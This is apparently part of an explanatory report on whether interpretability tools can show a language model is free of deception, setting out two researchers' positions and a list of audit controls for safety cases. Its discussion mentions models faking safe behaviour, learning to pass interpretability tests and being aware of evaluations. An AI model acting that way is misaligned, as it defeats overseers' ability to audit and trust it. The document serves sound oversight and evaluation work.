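In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan that could find most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and set 2027 as a target. He compared ordinary alignment training to the training set in machine learning and interpretability to the test set. Training on behaviour may teach a model to look safe, so examining its internals is valuable as a separate check. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train models on the output of interpretability tools, since the models might then learn to pass the test.

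Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same year. He argued that current tools have too many errors and blind spots to show that a model contains no deception. He didn't think studying behaviour alone would be reliable either, because a capable model could fake it. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one layer of defence among several, for example to explain strange behaviour or to make tests more trustworthy by suppressing a model's awareness of them.

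The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Amodei was describing a goal and Nanda was judging what to rely on. Likelihood ratios help make the remaining disagreement precise. Two tests that each have a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 if their results are independent among safe models and among unsafe ones. If both tests clear exactly the same models, safe and unsafe, the second adds nothing. Amodei's argument for a separate test set is a reason to expect some independence, while Nanda's concerns how high the ratio for interpretability alone can go.

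So far, the evidence from 2026 supports Nanda on claims of absence. Detection rates of 15% or 41% on planted flaws are far too low for a clean result to be much evidence that a model has no flaws. But Amodei's target date has not yet passed, and the NLA's advantage over the other tools in the auditing game is the kind of progress he predicted. Positive findings are already useful because a developer can follow them up, as Anthropic did with its faulty training data.

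### Controls an assessor could ask for

An assessor doesn't need to settle that debate to decide whether a particular piece of evidence belongs in a safety case. The following requests would cover the main failures at a reasonable cost:

- A precise statement of the claim the evidence supports, with the threshold for raising an alarm fixed before the audit. Without it, the developer can decide afterwards that an awkward finding doesn't matter.
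- The result of the same procedure on a network with random weights. Where a trained explainer is involved, the assessor should also see a control suited to it, such as a text-only baseline for a verbalizer, a random dictionary for a sparse autoencoder, or labels shuffled within each prompt for a deception probe.
- For steering experiments, a comparison with many random vectors of the same length, and a check that the model's output still makes sense. With a single random vector, nobody can tell how much the effect of such vectors varies.
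- The rate of alarms on ordinary use, with the number of transcripts. Fifty are too few to tell a rate of 4% from one of 10%.
- The rate of misses on models with planted flaws, built by several different methods and including students of other models. The auditors shouldn't know which models are flawed, and the set should contain clean ones.
- A list of the layers, tokens and transcripts that the audit covered, so that a claim of absence extends no further than the search.
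- A declaration of whether anyone used the method's output to train the model or to choose between versions of it. If so, the audit is no longer a separate test.

Most of these controls reuse a procedure that the developer has already built. Planting the flaws takes the most work, although Szablewski and colleagues found that imitation produces hard test models with little effort, and they have published theirs. If a developer can't estimate how often its audit misses a flaw, the assessor should give a clean result a likelihood ratio of 1 and judge the claim on the rest of the safety case.
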